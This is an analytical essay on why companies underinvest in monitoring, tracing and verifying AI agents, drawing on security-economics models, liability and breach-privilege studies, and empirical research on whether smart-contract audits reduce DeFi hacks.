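Varian also shows that the company that ends up doing the work is the one with the most to gain relative to its costs, which may not be the one that can do it at the lowest cost. When more parties of the same kind join, the efficient amount of effort rises because a failure would hurt more of them, but the amount they provide stays the same, so the shortfall grows. An agent that calls tools from ten suppliers has more companies with a stake in its safety than one that calls two, but none of them has a stronger reason to pay for monitoring.

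Investigation works differently, because a complete trace needs records from every company. Varian calls this the weakest-link case, in which reliability depends on the smallest effort, so no party gains by doing more than the least interested one. If the provider deletes its records after 30 days, the developer and deployer gain little by storing theirs for a year to investigate faults that only the provider's records can explain. Varian shows that parties with identical costs and benefits can avoid free riding and reach the efficient level on their own, since each knows that its effort is wasted unless it matches the rest. That result does not apply to a provider that bears 10% of the loss and a deployer that bears 40%, because the deployer benefits more from monitoring.

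In a thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, Lentso (2025) combined the two approaches by extending the Gordon–Loeb model to two connected firms. When the firms' protection adds together, they spend too little because each relies on the other. If they learn from experience, they reach this outcome more slowly but still reach it.

There is less direct evidence about agents. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that several companies hold the data needed to monitor a bank's agents and don't share it, and that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. Both claims fit the theory, but the article is an opinion piece with no measurements for either.

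Anderson and Moore note that some protective technologies cost more than they return until enough others adopt them, so firms wait for others to go first. SSH and IPsec, two methods of securing network connections, overcame this problem because each immediately benefited a firm that used it inside its own network. OpenTelemetry's trace format has the same advantage, since a company can use it to find slow tool calls even if none of its suppliers uses it. Records that only an investigator needs don't have this advantage.

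### The gain from shipping first

The spending model has only one period, so it leaves out the profit from launching before a competitor. Anderson and Moore call a common attitude in software, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational in many markets. Customers reward new features and early launches. Platform vendors have a further reason to hurry, because each new user makes the platform more attractive to the next one and to the companies that build on it. Strict security makes those companies' work harder, so a vendor tends to neglect it until it has won the market.

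Delay can make a socially worthwhile check unprofitable even for a company that bears every dollar of harm. The check in the earlier example costs $25,000 and prevents $72,000 of harm a year. If building it also delays the launch by six weeks, at $10,000 of lost profit a week, it costs the company $85,000 in the first year, so the company launches without it. But if $50,000 of the lost profit goes to a competitor with an equally good product, society doesn't lose that part. The check's cost to society is then $35,000, about half the harm it prevents.

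A company can sometimes sensibly wait until after launch to add the check, because a new agent with 50 users does little damage and its first weeks show which failures are worth watching for. However, traces differ from most security features because a developer can patch a flaw in version 3 but can't go back and record what version 1 did. If the company kept no trace of a run from the first month, it can't produce one when a victim complains.

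The hasty deployments in Sekuj's survey are consistent with a race of this kind, but they could also reflect ordinary optimism.

### Spending on verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a similar logic to the whole economy. For every task, it compares the cost of having an agent do the work with the cost of having a person verify the result. Companies hand a task to agents when that costs less than a human worker's wage. They verify the result only if doing so costs less than a verification budget *B*, the most they will pay for safety on that task.

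The cost of verifying a task is

*w* · *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* the time before the true outcome becomes clear and *S* the expert's stock of experience. Time matters because an error does damage for as long as it stays hidden. With made-up numbers, an expert at $120 an hour, a two-hour wait and an experience factor of 4 give a cost of $60. If the budget is $40, the company runs the agent unchecked. Better observability that reveals the outcome after one hour lowers the cost to $30, and the company checks. An expert with twice the experience would also cut the cost to $30, unless that expert charges twice as much.

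*B* rises with the share of losses the company bears. Suppose a $60 check would prevent $80 of expected harm. A company that bears all of the harm will pay up to $80 for the check, so it buys it, while a company that bears half will pay only up to $40 and doesn't. Catalini and colleagues describe a company that skips the check as betting that failure will cost it less than verification, while everyone else bears the remaining risk. They argue that liability for harm would raise *B* by making the company pay for failures.

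The model also predicts that the unverified part of agents' work will expand, because computing power makes agents cheaper every year while human attention and experience grow slowly. The paper measures the resulting harm as the amount of agent work, times the fraction that nobody verifies, times the degree to which agents depart from what people intended. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work, people verify 600, and a tenth of the rest departs from what people intended. That is 40 hours of harmful work. If agent work then grows tenfold to 10,000 hours while people can still verify only 600, harmful work grows more than twentyfold, to 940 hours.

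The prediction depends on whether AI systems can do the verifying. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI checks will become very cheap, but warn that a checker built like the agent will share its blind spots and approve the same mistakes. Their model represents this with a large penalty that they assume rather than estimate. Anthropic's classifiers are a partial counterexample because they became cheaper without weakening protection, though their task is narrower than judging an agent's actions. Catalini and colleagues' core model also takes the verification budget as given, so it explains the effects of a low budget better than it explains how low budgets are.

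### Whether reputation already does the work

When a company harms people, its own losses can include lost customers as well as lawsuits. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hypothetical manufacturer that counts revenue lost through a damaged reputation and the cost of successful lawsuits when it estimates what a breach would cost. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become a competitive advantage, because a company with a long record of resolved disputes and detected fraud can check new transactions more cheaply than a newcomer can.

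The risk of losing customers can lead a shop to spend considerably more on monitoring. In the example where the shop bore 23.5% of the harm, suppose each leak does $400 of harm and two thirds of the customers who notice a leak stop buying. If 30% notice, the shop loses one customer for every five leaks. If each would have brought $300 of profit, the shop loses another $60 per leak, or 15% of the harm. Its effective share rises to 38.5%, and it now spends about $12,000 instead of nothing, which is still less than a quarter of the efficient amount.

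Reputation can even lead to too much spending. A customer who leaves for an equally good shop costs the first shop $300 but society very little. If one publicized incident costs a company one and a half times the harm it did, the formula gives spending of about $72,500, well above the efficient $50,000. Large, well-known companies may be in this position when their failures make the news.

Several facts support the view that companies bear more of the loss than their contracts suggest. About half of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied mainly serve their company's own employees, so many of their mistakes harm the company itself. Meta treated its March incident as an emergency although, by its own account, nothing had leaked outside the company. Anthropic paid for an expensive first generation of weapons classifiers, although most of the people they protect have no connection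 to the company. Fear of regulation or a sincere wish to prevent deaths may explain that decision as well as concern for its reputation does, but Anthropic would not have made it if it had considered only its contractual liability.

These three facts don't measure the loss share, and they all concern harm that the company could see or that would be impossible to hide. Concern for reputation is a much weaker incentive when the victim of a leak never finds out about it. If the victim was never a customer, the company also can't lose their business.

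## Why buyers rarely reward good records and companies may avoid keeping them

Customers could correct part of the underinvestment by paying more for agents with good records. A shop that can't explain an $1,800 refund has reason to want a full trace next time. But it will pay extra only if it can tell which agents keep full traces. The companies that would have to keep these records may also have reasons not to.

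### Two agents that look alike

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In its main example, used cars, a buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what the average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale drops. Buyers then lower their offers, and more of the better cars leave the market.

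In Akerlof's model, this continues until nobody trades. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from every sale if both could see the quality. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer on average, so buyers refuse to pay 1. The same happens at any price *p*, because the cars on offer are worth on average only three quarters of *p* to a buyer.

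Suppose vendors sell online shops two kinds of customer-service agent. The basic agent stores only token counts and error messages, and costs the vendor $20,000 a year per shop. The better agent also keeps full traces and sends alerts, which raises the cost to $36,000. A shop that knew the difference would pay up to $25,000 for the basic agent and $45,000 for the better one. But both perform equally well in a demonstration, so if half the agents on the market are of each kind, a shop will pay at most the average, $35,000. The vendor of the better agent loses $1,000 on every sale and either leaves the market or removes the traces. Only the basic agent is then sold, and each sale creates a combined gain of $5,000 for the shop and vendor instead of $9,000.

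Even if the average price covered its costs, the better vendor could save $16,000 by removing the traces and still charge the same. Akerlof points out that in such markets the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, by raising the average, rather than to the seller who paid for it.

Logs are easier to inspect than a used engine, because the shop can run a test refund and ask to see the trace. It's harder to check whether the trace will be complete when the payments system times out, whether the model provider will still have its part of the trace after six weeks, and whether anyone responds to the alerts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the leading AI companies, which rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how a system behaves or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results.

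Akerlof's argument also applies only when the seller knows more than the buyer. If an agent is so new that the vendor can't predict its failures either, both sides can trade at a price that reflects their shared uncertainty. Even a fully informed buyer may refuse to pay for a check that mostly protects people outside the sale.

### Warranties, certificates and large buyers

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licenses as ways to reduce uncertainty about quality. A guarantee separates good vendors from bad ones if it would cost the bad ones more. For example, the better vendor could promise to pay $500 for every disputed refund it can't explain within five days. With full traces, it might fail twice a year, pay $1,000 and still earn $8,000 at a price of $45,000. If the basic vendor made the same promise and failed 60 times, it would pay $30,000 and lose $5,000 overall. Shops could then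 trust the promise, as long as the vendor had enough money to keep it. They learn much less from a contract that caps liability at a year's fees, because a careless vendor could afford to offer that too.

A certificate can serve the same purpose if an agent with poor records would fail the examination required to get it. Vendors could also show buyers sample traces. If buyers assumed the worst about any vendor that refused, the best vendors would show theirs first and the others would have to follow. This works only if buyers ask for traces and know that the vendor hasn't picked its best runs.

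Large buyers can go further and write logging into their contracts. The best evidence that this works comes from Microsoft's online email service. CIO Dive reported that state-linked intruders stole about 60,000 US State Department emails from the service in 2023. The department noticed before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that it paid extra for. Lawmakers then criticized Microsoft for charging for them. In September 2023, Microsoft began giving all government and commercial customers a wider set of logs at no extra charge. After a six-month pilot, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced expanded logs for every federal agency that used Microsoft's audit product, whatever license it had. Microsoft would turn the logs on automatically and store them for 180 days by default instead of 90.

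The State Department's purchase shows that a well-informed buyer will sometimes pay for good records. The government's pressure also helped commercial customers who could never have negotiated such terms alone. But it isn't clear how much of the change came from buying power. CISA's director said the agency had worked with Microsoft for over a year, but the theft and lawmakers' criticism came in the same period. According to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*, the government board that reviewed the theft called for a minimum standard of default logging across cloud services. Such a standard would protect customers who don't know to ask for logs.

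Agents are a harder case because a full trace needs records from several companies, and a buyer may have a contract with only one of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy advanced AI systems, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defense. A small shop could benefit if vendors then sold everyone the version they built for governments.

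### Why a record can cost its keeper

A company may avoid keeping records even if its customers would pay for them, because victims can use the records as evidence against it. In Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, a company bears the same share of losses however much it spends, but logging can raise that share by helping victims prove their claims.

Suppose all the harm from the agent with an expected loss of $200,000 a year falls on outsiders, and the company pays for whatever harm they can prove. Without logs, they can prove 20% of it. Spending $50,000 on logging halves the harm but lets them prove 80% of what remains.

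| | No logs | With logs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Harm that victims can prove | 20% | 80% |
| Company pays victims | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Company pays for logging | $0 | $50,000 |
| Company's total cost | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| Harm without compensation | $160,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm plus logging, for everyone | $200,000 | $150,000 |

Logging makes society as a whole $50,000 better off and the company $90,000 worse off, so the company prefers no logs.

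Cheaper logging wouldn't solve this problem. Even if logs were free, the company would pay $80,000 with them and $40,000 without. Logging quadruples the share of harm that can be proved, so free logs would save the company money only if they cut the harm to less than a quarter of what it would be without them, or below $50,000.

The result reverses if the company suffers enough of the harm itself. If it bears a fraction *d* directly and pays for the part of the rest that victims can prove, it expects to lose $40,000 + $160,000*d* without logs and $130,000 + $20,000*d* with them, so logging saves money once *d* exceeds about 64%. A liability rule that counts missing records against the company could also reverse the result.

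A company might also buy protection that leaves no record. Suppose a live check that stores nothing costs $10,000 and reduces the harm to $120,000. The company would then pay victims $24,000, for a total of $34,000, which is $6,000 less than with no protection. It would install the check, but nobody could later find out why the remaining failures had happened.

### What lawyers do after a data breach

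Companies already face a similar choice after a data breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Under US law, a company can often keep its communications with lawyers out of court, along with documents it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. Breached companies therefore often have a lawyer hire and direct the investigators. But after rulings in two breach cases, one involving the bank Capital One, many lawyers doubted they could keep an investigator's report confidential.

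Many lawyers responded by avoiding reports. None of the 23 in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers particularly wanted to keep recommendations out of writing. If an investigator recommends nine improvements and the company makes three, victims of the next breach can argue that one of the other six would have prevented it.

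Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that companies find it harder to learn from a breach without a written report. The employees who heard the advice may leave, and IT managers have no document to support a request for money. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses for a client to block or allow. Lawyers were also more willing to request a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to produce one. Many lawyers, though, thought spoken advice was enough. The study didn't measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches later, and interviews can't establish how common each practice is.

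These lawyers limited written analysis after an incident, but software creates an agent's trace before anyone knows of a problem. US courts rarely let companies withhold security work done before a breach. For example, a court refused to let the health insurer Premera withhold technology audits from before its breach. A company that feared disclosing its agent's traces would therefore have to avoid creating them or delete them early.

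Most people in the study doubted that such fears stop companies from doing preventive work, because avoiding a breach is worth much more to a company than avoiding an embarrassing document. This is a good objection to the example above, but a data breach often badly damages the company itself, while an agent that sends a customer's address to a stranger may do its deployer almost no harm. The study is therefore strong evidence that companies suppress written findings, but only indirect evidence that they will avoid keeping traces.

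Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim involving an agent. They also want governments to clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. A large insurance payout would give a company a reason to commission the report, but the company might fear that sharing it with the insurer would let victims' lawyers obtain it. Schwarcz and colleagues found no US case that directly settled whether sharing a report with a cyber insurer has this effect. They propose keeping investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer directs them, while requiring breached companies to disclose specific forensic evidence. Investigators could then write frankly, and victims would still have evidence to use in court.

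### When a record protects its keeper

Logs can also defeat false claims. If a customer insists that the shop's agent promised $500 in compensation, the stored conversation can show that it offered $50. If a model update caused a wrongful refund, the trace helps the shop recover money from its suppliers, up to the limits in their contracts.

These savings can outweigh the extra payments to victims. In the example, logging left the company $90,000 worse off. If it would otherwise pay $120,000 a year for false or exaggerated claims, and could use traces to defeat 80% of them, it would save $96,000 and choose to keep logs. A company is most likely to come out ahead by logging if it gets many complaints and has to pay unless it can disprove them.

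Some lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed did request reports when a regulator would want to see that the company had responded well. One warned that a judge might see a report without recommendations as an attempt to hide information from victims.

Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit. If the records were lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be restored or replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side's case. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable, or decide the case against that party.

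But the rule doesn't require anyone to create a log, and it doesn't punish routine deletion by a company that had no reason to expect a lawsuit. If the shop deletes every trace after 30 days and first hears of a leak from the victim in week six, it probably hasn't violated the rule. A company that wants to avoid both damaging evidence and penalties can therefore record less from the start.

### From a trace to a remedy

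Even a complete trace does little for victims unless somebody can read it, question the company about it and order a remedy. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) treat accountability as a relationship in which a company must answer to somebody with these powers. A log can provide evidence for that process but can't replace it.

Researchers examined 63 documents about agents to see how much of the process is visible to the public. They chose 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, that had enough detail to analyze. One main coder judged how clearly each document described various functions.

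| Function | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The method partly explains this gap. Documents qualified only if they described a mechanism through which an agent acts, and a research paper on tool use has little reason to discuss complaints. The 17 other sources showed a similar pattern. Nine had clear traces, one had a clear way to challenge an action, and none had a clear way to repair the effect. But that sample is small, and no second person checked the coding. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that companies may have procedures they don't publish.

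Shi and DiFranzo's main argument, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that observability can become a substitute for accountability when users and victims have to find and prove an error after it's too late to prevent the harm. For example, the trace may contain the whole message in which the shop's agent sent the woman's address to a stranger, but she doesn't know that an agent sent it, can't find the right record and has nobody at the shop who must hear her complaint.

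They suggest giving each consequential action an identifier and showing each audience only the information it needs. The woman would receive a notice explaining what the agent disclosed, which company was responsible and how to request a review. The company would keep the evidence long enough for her to discover the problem, and longer once a dispute began. Each step would also make her loss easier to prove, so a company that pays only for proven harm has a reason to build traces that its engineers can use but victims can't.

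Records also burden the employees who appear in them. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Of these, 16% said their organization had to record information it would prefer not to record, and 15% said it failed to record information it should or would like to record. In 23 cases, employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One respondent described people who changed data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

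Overall, though, of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organization, 50 called the changes positive, and some said employees had become more careful. The researchers recruited respondents through an online survey platform, and most of them had five years of experience or less. The survey also covered many systems besides agents, so it is better evidence that employees sometimes evade records than of how often they would do so with agents.

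An employee who approves the shop's refunds could easily do the same, approving every request within seconds and typing "checked" as the reason. The trace would then show a human approval for an $1,800 refund that nobody had examined. The shop could also record how long the employee had each request open, which would make this easier to detect but would mean closer surveillance of its staff.

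## Whether smart-contract audits reduced losses

A certificate from an outside examiner helps buyers only if certified products cause less harm. The best evidence on whether voluntary examinations reduce harm comes from smart contracts, because researchers can compare thousands of published audits with recorded thefts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that holds and moves assets according to its own rules. A DeFi (decentralized finance) protocol is a financial service, such as lending or currency exchange, run by smart contracts. A flaw in the code can let a thief empty a protocol in minutes, and most of the loss falls on its depositors.

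### How an audit works

A protocol's developers choose an auditor and pay a fixed fee, usually before launch. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) says that auditors usually read the code, scan it with software for common errors, and run it in a test environment. They also check whether users could profit from manipulating the protocol, for example by distorting the price of collateral. The developers then fix the flaws, and the auditors test again and issue a report listing each flaw and its severity. The process typically takes two to four weeks.

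Anyone can sell a smart-contract audit, because the field has no licenses and no generally accepted standard. Financial auditors, by contrast, need a license and must follow standards that regulators enforce. The cheapest firms charge a few hundred dollars for a smart-contract audit, while well-known ones charge thousands. Two teams can therefore both advertise their protocols as "audited" even though their auditors did very different amounts of work.

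The reports also vary. *Do We Agree on What an "Audit" Is?* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, 2026) examined 160 reports from 26 firms that had each published at least 200. All the reports described the flaws in detail, and 90% stated which parts of the code the auditors reviewed. But only 26% defined their severity labels, and only one report identified the exact version of the code. Without the version, readers can't tell whether the auditors reviewed the code that now holds their money. Only one report had all ten features that the researchers consider essential, though their strict standard deliberately included some rare features.

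Severity labels can also mislead developers. Qasse and colleagues recount that an auditor rated an arithmetic error in the Uranium Finance protocol as low severity. The protocol's team later realized the error was critical and wrote a fix, but a thief took about $50 million before the fix was in place.

Investors nevertheless treat audits as good news. Landsman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that protocols' token prices rose after audit announcements and that audited protocols attracted more deposits. So audits can pay for themselves as marketing whether or not they prevent thefts.

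### Any audit compared with none

To find out whether audits prevent thefts, Landsman and colleagues studied 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Of these, 46% had an audit before launch. About 200 were hacked, most within six months of launch, and the average hack cost more than $20 million.

The study estimates the effect of audits in several ways. For each estimate, the table below shows the risk of a hack for an audited protocol that would have had a 4% risk, about the average, without the audit.

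| What the study compares | Method | Risk with the audit | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any audit with none | Adjustment for known features | 5.3% | Borderline |
| Any audit with none | Matched pairs | 4.6% | No |
| Any audit with none | FBI warning | About 9% | No |
| Top-tier audit with none | Adjustment for known features | 5.7% | Yes |
| Top-tier audit with lower-tier audit | Heckman correction | About 5% | No |
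| Top-tier audit with anything else | ChatGPT's release | 0.03% | Yes |
| Top-tier audit with anything else | Mix of blockchains | 0.05% | Yes |

Audited protocols suffered more hacks than unaudited ones, even after the researchers adjusted for features such as size and funding. The audits probably didn't cause this. A better explanation is selection bias, meaning that the protocols that chose audits were already riskier. For example, 25% of audited protocols used oracles, compared with 12% of unaudited ones. Oracles feed outside data such as prices into a smart contract, which gives attackers another way in.

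To reduce this bias, Landsman and colleagues matched 1,425 audited protocols with 1,425 unaudited ones that had similar features. About half of the apparent harm disappeared, and the rest could easily be due to chance. Matching can't correct for differences the researchers didn't observe, such as the programmers' skill. The matching also left out several hundred audited protocols, which tended to be the more complex ones.

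The matched comparison is too imprecise to show whether audits reduced hacks. Its 95% confidence interval for the risk of a hack runs from about 3.3% to 6.3%, so audits may have prevented one hack in six or increased hacks by more than half. Because hacks are rare, researchers need very large samples to detect a modest benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 4% to 3%, they would need about 10,600 protocols, half of them audited, which is more than twice as many as the whole study covers.

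The study also uses instruments, which are outside events or conditions that make some protocols more likely to get an audit but don't otherwise affect their risk. If hacks then become less common among those protocols, the audits are probably the reason. In August 2022, for example, the FBI warned investors about thefts from DeFi protocols and advised them to check for an independent audit. Landsman and colleagues expected the warning to matter most for protocols whose token holders vote on decisions, since those investors could demand an audit. The share of these protocols with an audit rose by 11 percentage points relative to the others.

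This method gives only an imprecise estimate of the risk of a hack, with a margin of error running from almost no risk to 96%. The warning was a weak instrument. Its F-statistic, a standard measure of instrument strength, is about 6, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. The warning could also have led the same investors to demand other precautions, which would then explain part of any drop in hacks.

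### Whether the best-known auditors do better

Landsman and colleagues call an auditor "top-tier" if it recently ranked among the three largest by market share. Firms that qualified at some point include CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken. Market share may not be a good guide to how carefully a firm reads code.

Before any correction for selection, clients of top-tier auditors had more hacks than unaudited protocols. The Heckman correction is meant to remove this selection bias. It predicts which protocols will buy an audit, then uses that prediction to estimate and adjust for differences in audited protocols that the researchers couldn't observe. With this correction, the study finds no benefit from a top-tier auditor over a lower-tier one. But the correction only accounts for the decision to have an audit, so riskier protocols may still have chosen better-known auditors, which would hide a real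 benefit.

The researchers also use the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an instrument. They argue that teams with good programmers could then check more of their own code and had less need for an expensive auditor. They count a team as having good programmers if it had a public GitHub repository, as about 7% of protocols did. After ChatGPT's release, these protocols' use of top-tier auditors fell by 17 percentage points relative to the others, while their hacks rose. The researchers attribute the rise in hacks to the reduced use of these auditors.

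The size of the estimated effect is hard to believe. The study reports a coefficient of −1.71, which is a shift in the score that a probit model converts into a probability using the bell curve. A 4% risk corresponds to a score of −1.75. Subtracting 1.71 gives −3.46, or a risk of about 0.03%. Top-tier auditors would thus prevent more than 99% of hacks, or about 94% at the cautious end of the margin of error.

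The estimate for losses is even less credible. The paper calls it significant, but the coefficient is −5.5 with a standard error of 5.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. The paper defines this measure as the logarithm of one plus the loss in millions of dollars, so a $20 million theft scores about 3 and no theft scores 0. Even if top-tier auditors saved every client from a certain $20 million theft, the average score would fall by only about 3, not 5.5. If the researchers used dollars instead of millions, a fall of 5.5 is possible, but only if about a third of the affected protocols would otherwise have suffered such a theft.

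ChatGPT may also have affected hacks directly, which would make it a bad instrument. In the researchers' test, the early model GPT-3.5 found 63% of the known flaws in a set of smart contracts. If developers used ChatGPT to fix their code, they would have had fewer hacks despite hiring fewer top-tier auditors, so the method would underestimate the auditors' value. But attackers could also have used it to find flaws in public code, and the extra hacks would make the method overestimate the auditors' value. The study can't separate these effects.

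The study uses the same instrument to evaluate bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. After ChatGPT's release, hacks among protocols with public code fell relative to hacks among other protocols. The change of direction between the two analyses is a reason to distrust both estimates, although they don't strictly contradict each other, because one compares protocols at launch and the other follows them month by month.

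The researchers tested whether protocols with public code were already following a different trend before the release, but the test covers May 2022 to April 2023, so about half of that period falls after the release. The relevant sample is also small. If the average rates apply to the 1,627 protocols in the ChatGPT analysis, only about 110 had public code, and about five of those were hacked.

The final method compares 192 protocols launched in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some groups of blockchains host more protocols governed by token holders, and the researchers expect the extra scrutiny there to reduce demand for top-tier auditors. This method also implies almost perfect protection. At the average rate, though, only about eight of the 192 protocols would have been hacked. Blockchains also differ in other ways that affect theft, such as how much money they hold.

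The study doesn't establish that better auditors help, though a moderate benefit would be consistent with most of these results and with common sense. Its estimates are also not evidence that hiring a famous auditor nearly eliminates the risk.

### What a missed flaw costs the auditor

Auditors have more reason to be careful if they lose business when they miss a flaw. Landsman and colleagues find that an auditor loses about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months of a hack on a client. That is about a fifth of the average share among the six large auditors they studied. They find no clear loss after six months or after a year. When the theft is ten times as large, the auditor loses only about half a percentage point more. These estimates are rough because the study covers only six auditors.

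In August 2021, a hacker took more than $600 million from Poly Network, a service for moving assets between blockchains that CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited. CertiK's market share fell from about 35% to 25% and then recovered. PeckShield's share recovered only partly, while Hacken's fell from between 15% and 20% to below 5% and stayed there. The researchers suggest that the auditors' responses explain the difference, because CertiK quickly published a detailed technical explanation and Hacken mostly reassured its clients in private. If so, an auditor that fails to prevent a theft can still protect its reputation by explaining it well. But many other things could explain how three firms' market shares changed after one hack.

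Protocols react more strongly to their own losses. After being hacked, a protocol with a lower-tier auditor has about 3.6 times the odds of switching to a top-tier one. After large hacks elsewhere, new protocols that use oracles become about 5 percentage points more likely to hire a top-tier auditor and 5 points less likely to hire a lower-tier one. Worried buyers will therefore pay for a better-known auditor, even with little evidence that it will protect them.

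### Why counts of hacked projects prove little

Industry reports often count how many hacked projects had an audit. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) found an audit in 105 of 218 cases between January 2022 and March 2026, which a critic could take as evidence that audits don't work. However, *This firm studied DeFi hacks and found riskier protocols share one trait* (Flanagan) reports that in a study by Exponential, a risk-rating company, most protocols with user losses had no audit.

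Neither count shows whether audits work, because both leave out the protocols that avoided a hack. Suppose 800 of 1,000 protocols have an audit, and hackers breach 2% of the audited protocols and 5% of the rest. That makes 16 audited protocols and 10 unaudited ones. About 62% of the hacked protocols would have an audit, even though audited protocols would be less than half as likely to suffer a hack.

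Audited projects made up 48% of the hacked projects in Beyer's count, close to the 46% of protocols that had an audit in the study by Landsman and colleagues. This suggests that audits made little difference, but the comparison is crude because Beyer also includes companies such as cryptocurrency exchanges, and the two studies define an audited project differently.

Exponential also compared rates, and found that protocols without a published audit were 68% more likely to suffer a hack or other serious trouble. Selection bias could still distort this comparison. A team that skips an audit may also be careless about passwords and testing, which would make audits look more protective than they are. In the data from Landsman and colleagues, selection seems to work the other way, because protocols with riskier designs bought more audits.

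Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In Beyer's data, the audited share of hacked projects fell from 70% in 2023 to 29% in 2025. Audits may have improved, fewer projects may have bought them, or attackers may have switched to other targets.

Counting dollars creates another problem, because one theft can dominate the total. In 2025, attackers stole $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit by phishing, tricking people into approving the theft. Beyer puts that year's losses at audited projects at about $1.67 billion. This figure must include Bybit, since all other losses that year came to only $0.92 billion. So the Bybit theft, which a review of smart-contract code wasn't meant to prevent, makes up about a third of the $4.3 billion that Beyer attributes to audited projects over the whole period.

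### Where the money went

Beyer, who works at the audit firm Oak Security, also compared the flaws auditors find with the methods thieves use. The study covers 23,818 flaws from the public reports of 22 firms and $7.76 billion in losses from the 218 hacks.

| Type of problem | Share of auditors' findings | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program's logic | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Weak limits on who can do what | 9.8% | 12.8% |
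| Manipulation of prices or oracles | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Stolen private keys | Negligible | 24.4% |
| Phishing and social engineering | Negligible | 19.5% |

A private key is the secret code that authorizes transfers from an account. Stolen keys and phishing caused 44% of losses. Beyer's summary gives 49.6% for theft through keys, phishing and social engineering, but the detailed figures add up to that only if they include attacks on software suppliers and voting systems. Excluding Bybit, keys and phishing caused about 31% of losses.

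An ordinary audit barely addresses these thefts, because auditors review code, not how employees store keys or respond to emails. A protocol that passes an excellent audit could still lose all its funds if an employee opens a malicious attachment.

Logic errors may cause few losses because auditors find them and developers fix them before launch, so the mismatch between findings and losses doesn't show that audits fail at their own task. The 22 firms reported 4,098 flaws of high or critical severity, and some of these would probably have led to thefts, though it is unclear how many. Beyer cites earlier research on 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable, which found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them.

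In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) examined 135 hacks from the first half of 2026, which cost about $940 million. They found earlier public audits for 68 of the affected projects. In 46 of these cases, the attack used something outside the scope of every audit they could find. In 20, at least one audit had covered it, and the other two cases were unclear. The attacks outside the scope caused 94% of the losses in this group, or 72% excluding the two largest attacks.

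Two of the researchers work for ack3, a cybersecurity company. Their results also fit two explanations. Audits may remove most serious flaws within their scope, leaving attackers to look elsewhere, or attackers may have easier targets than code. Either way, users who see that a project is "audited" can't assume that the audit covered the part most likely to fail.

Hacken, another audit firm, reports a similar pattern. A notice on its *The Euler Finance Hack Explained* lists 67 incidents and $764 million in losses for the second quarter of 2026, with 88% from operational failures. Security companies have a reason to stress such failures because they can sell services that cover them.

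### Euler and the upgrade that auditors missed

Euler Finance let people borrow against assets they had deposited. In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from it, although rekt.news' *Euler Finance* lists six auditors for the protocol. The flaw came from an upgrade that added a function for donating deposits to Euler's reserves. Stephens, who heads the audit firm Veridise, explains that this function, unlike every other one that moved funds, didn't check whether users could still cover their debts.

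The attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, to build up a large position with both deposits and debts. The attacker then donated part of the deposits, which left the position unable to cover its debts. Euler offered a discount to anyone who took over such a position, so the attacker took it over from a second account and withdrew more than the takeover had cost.

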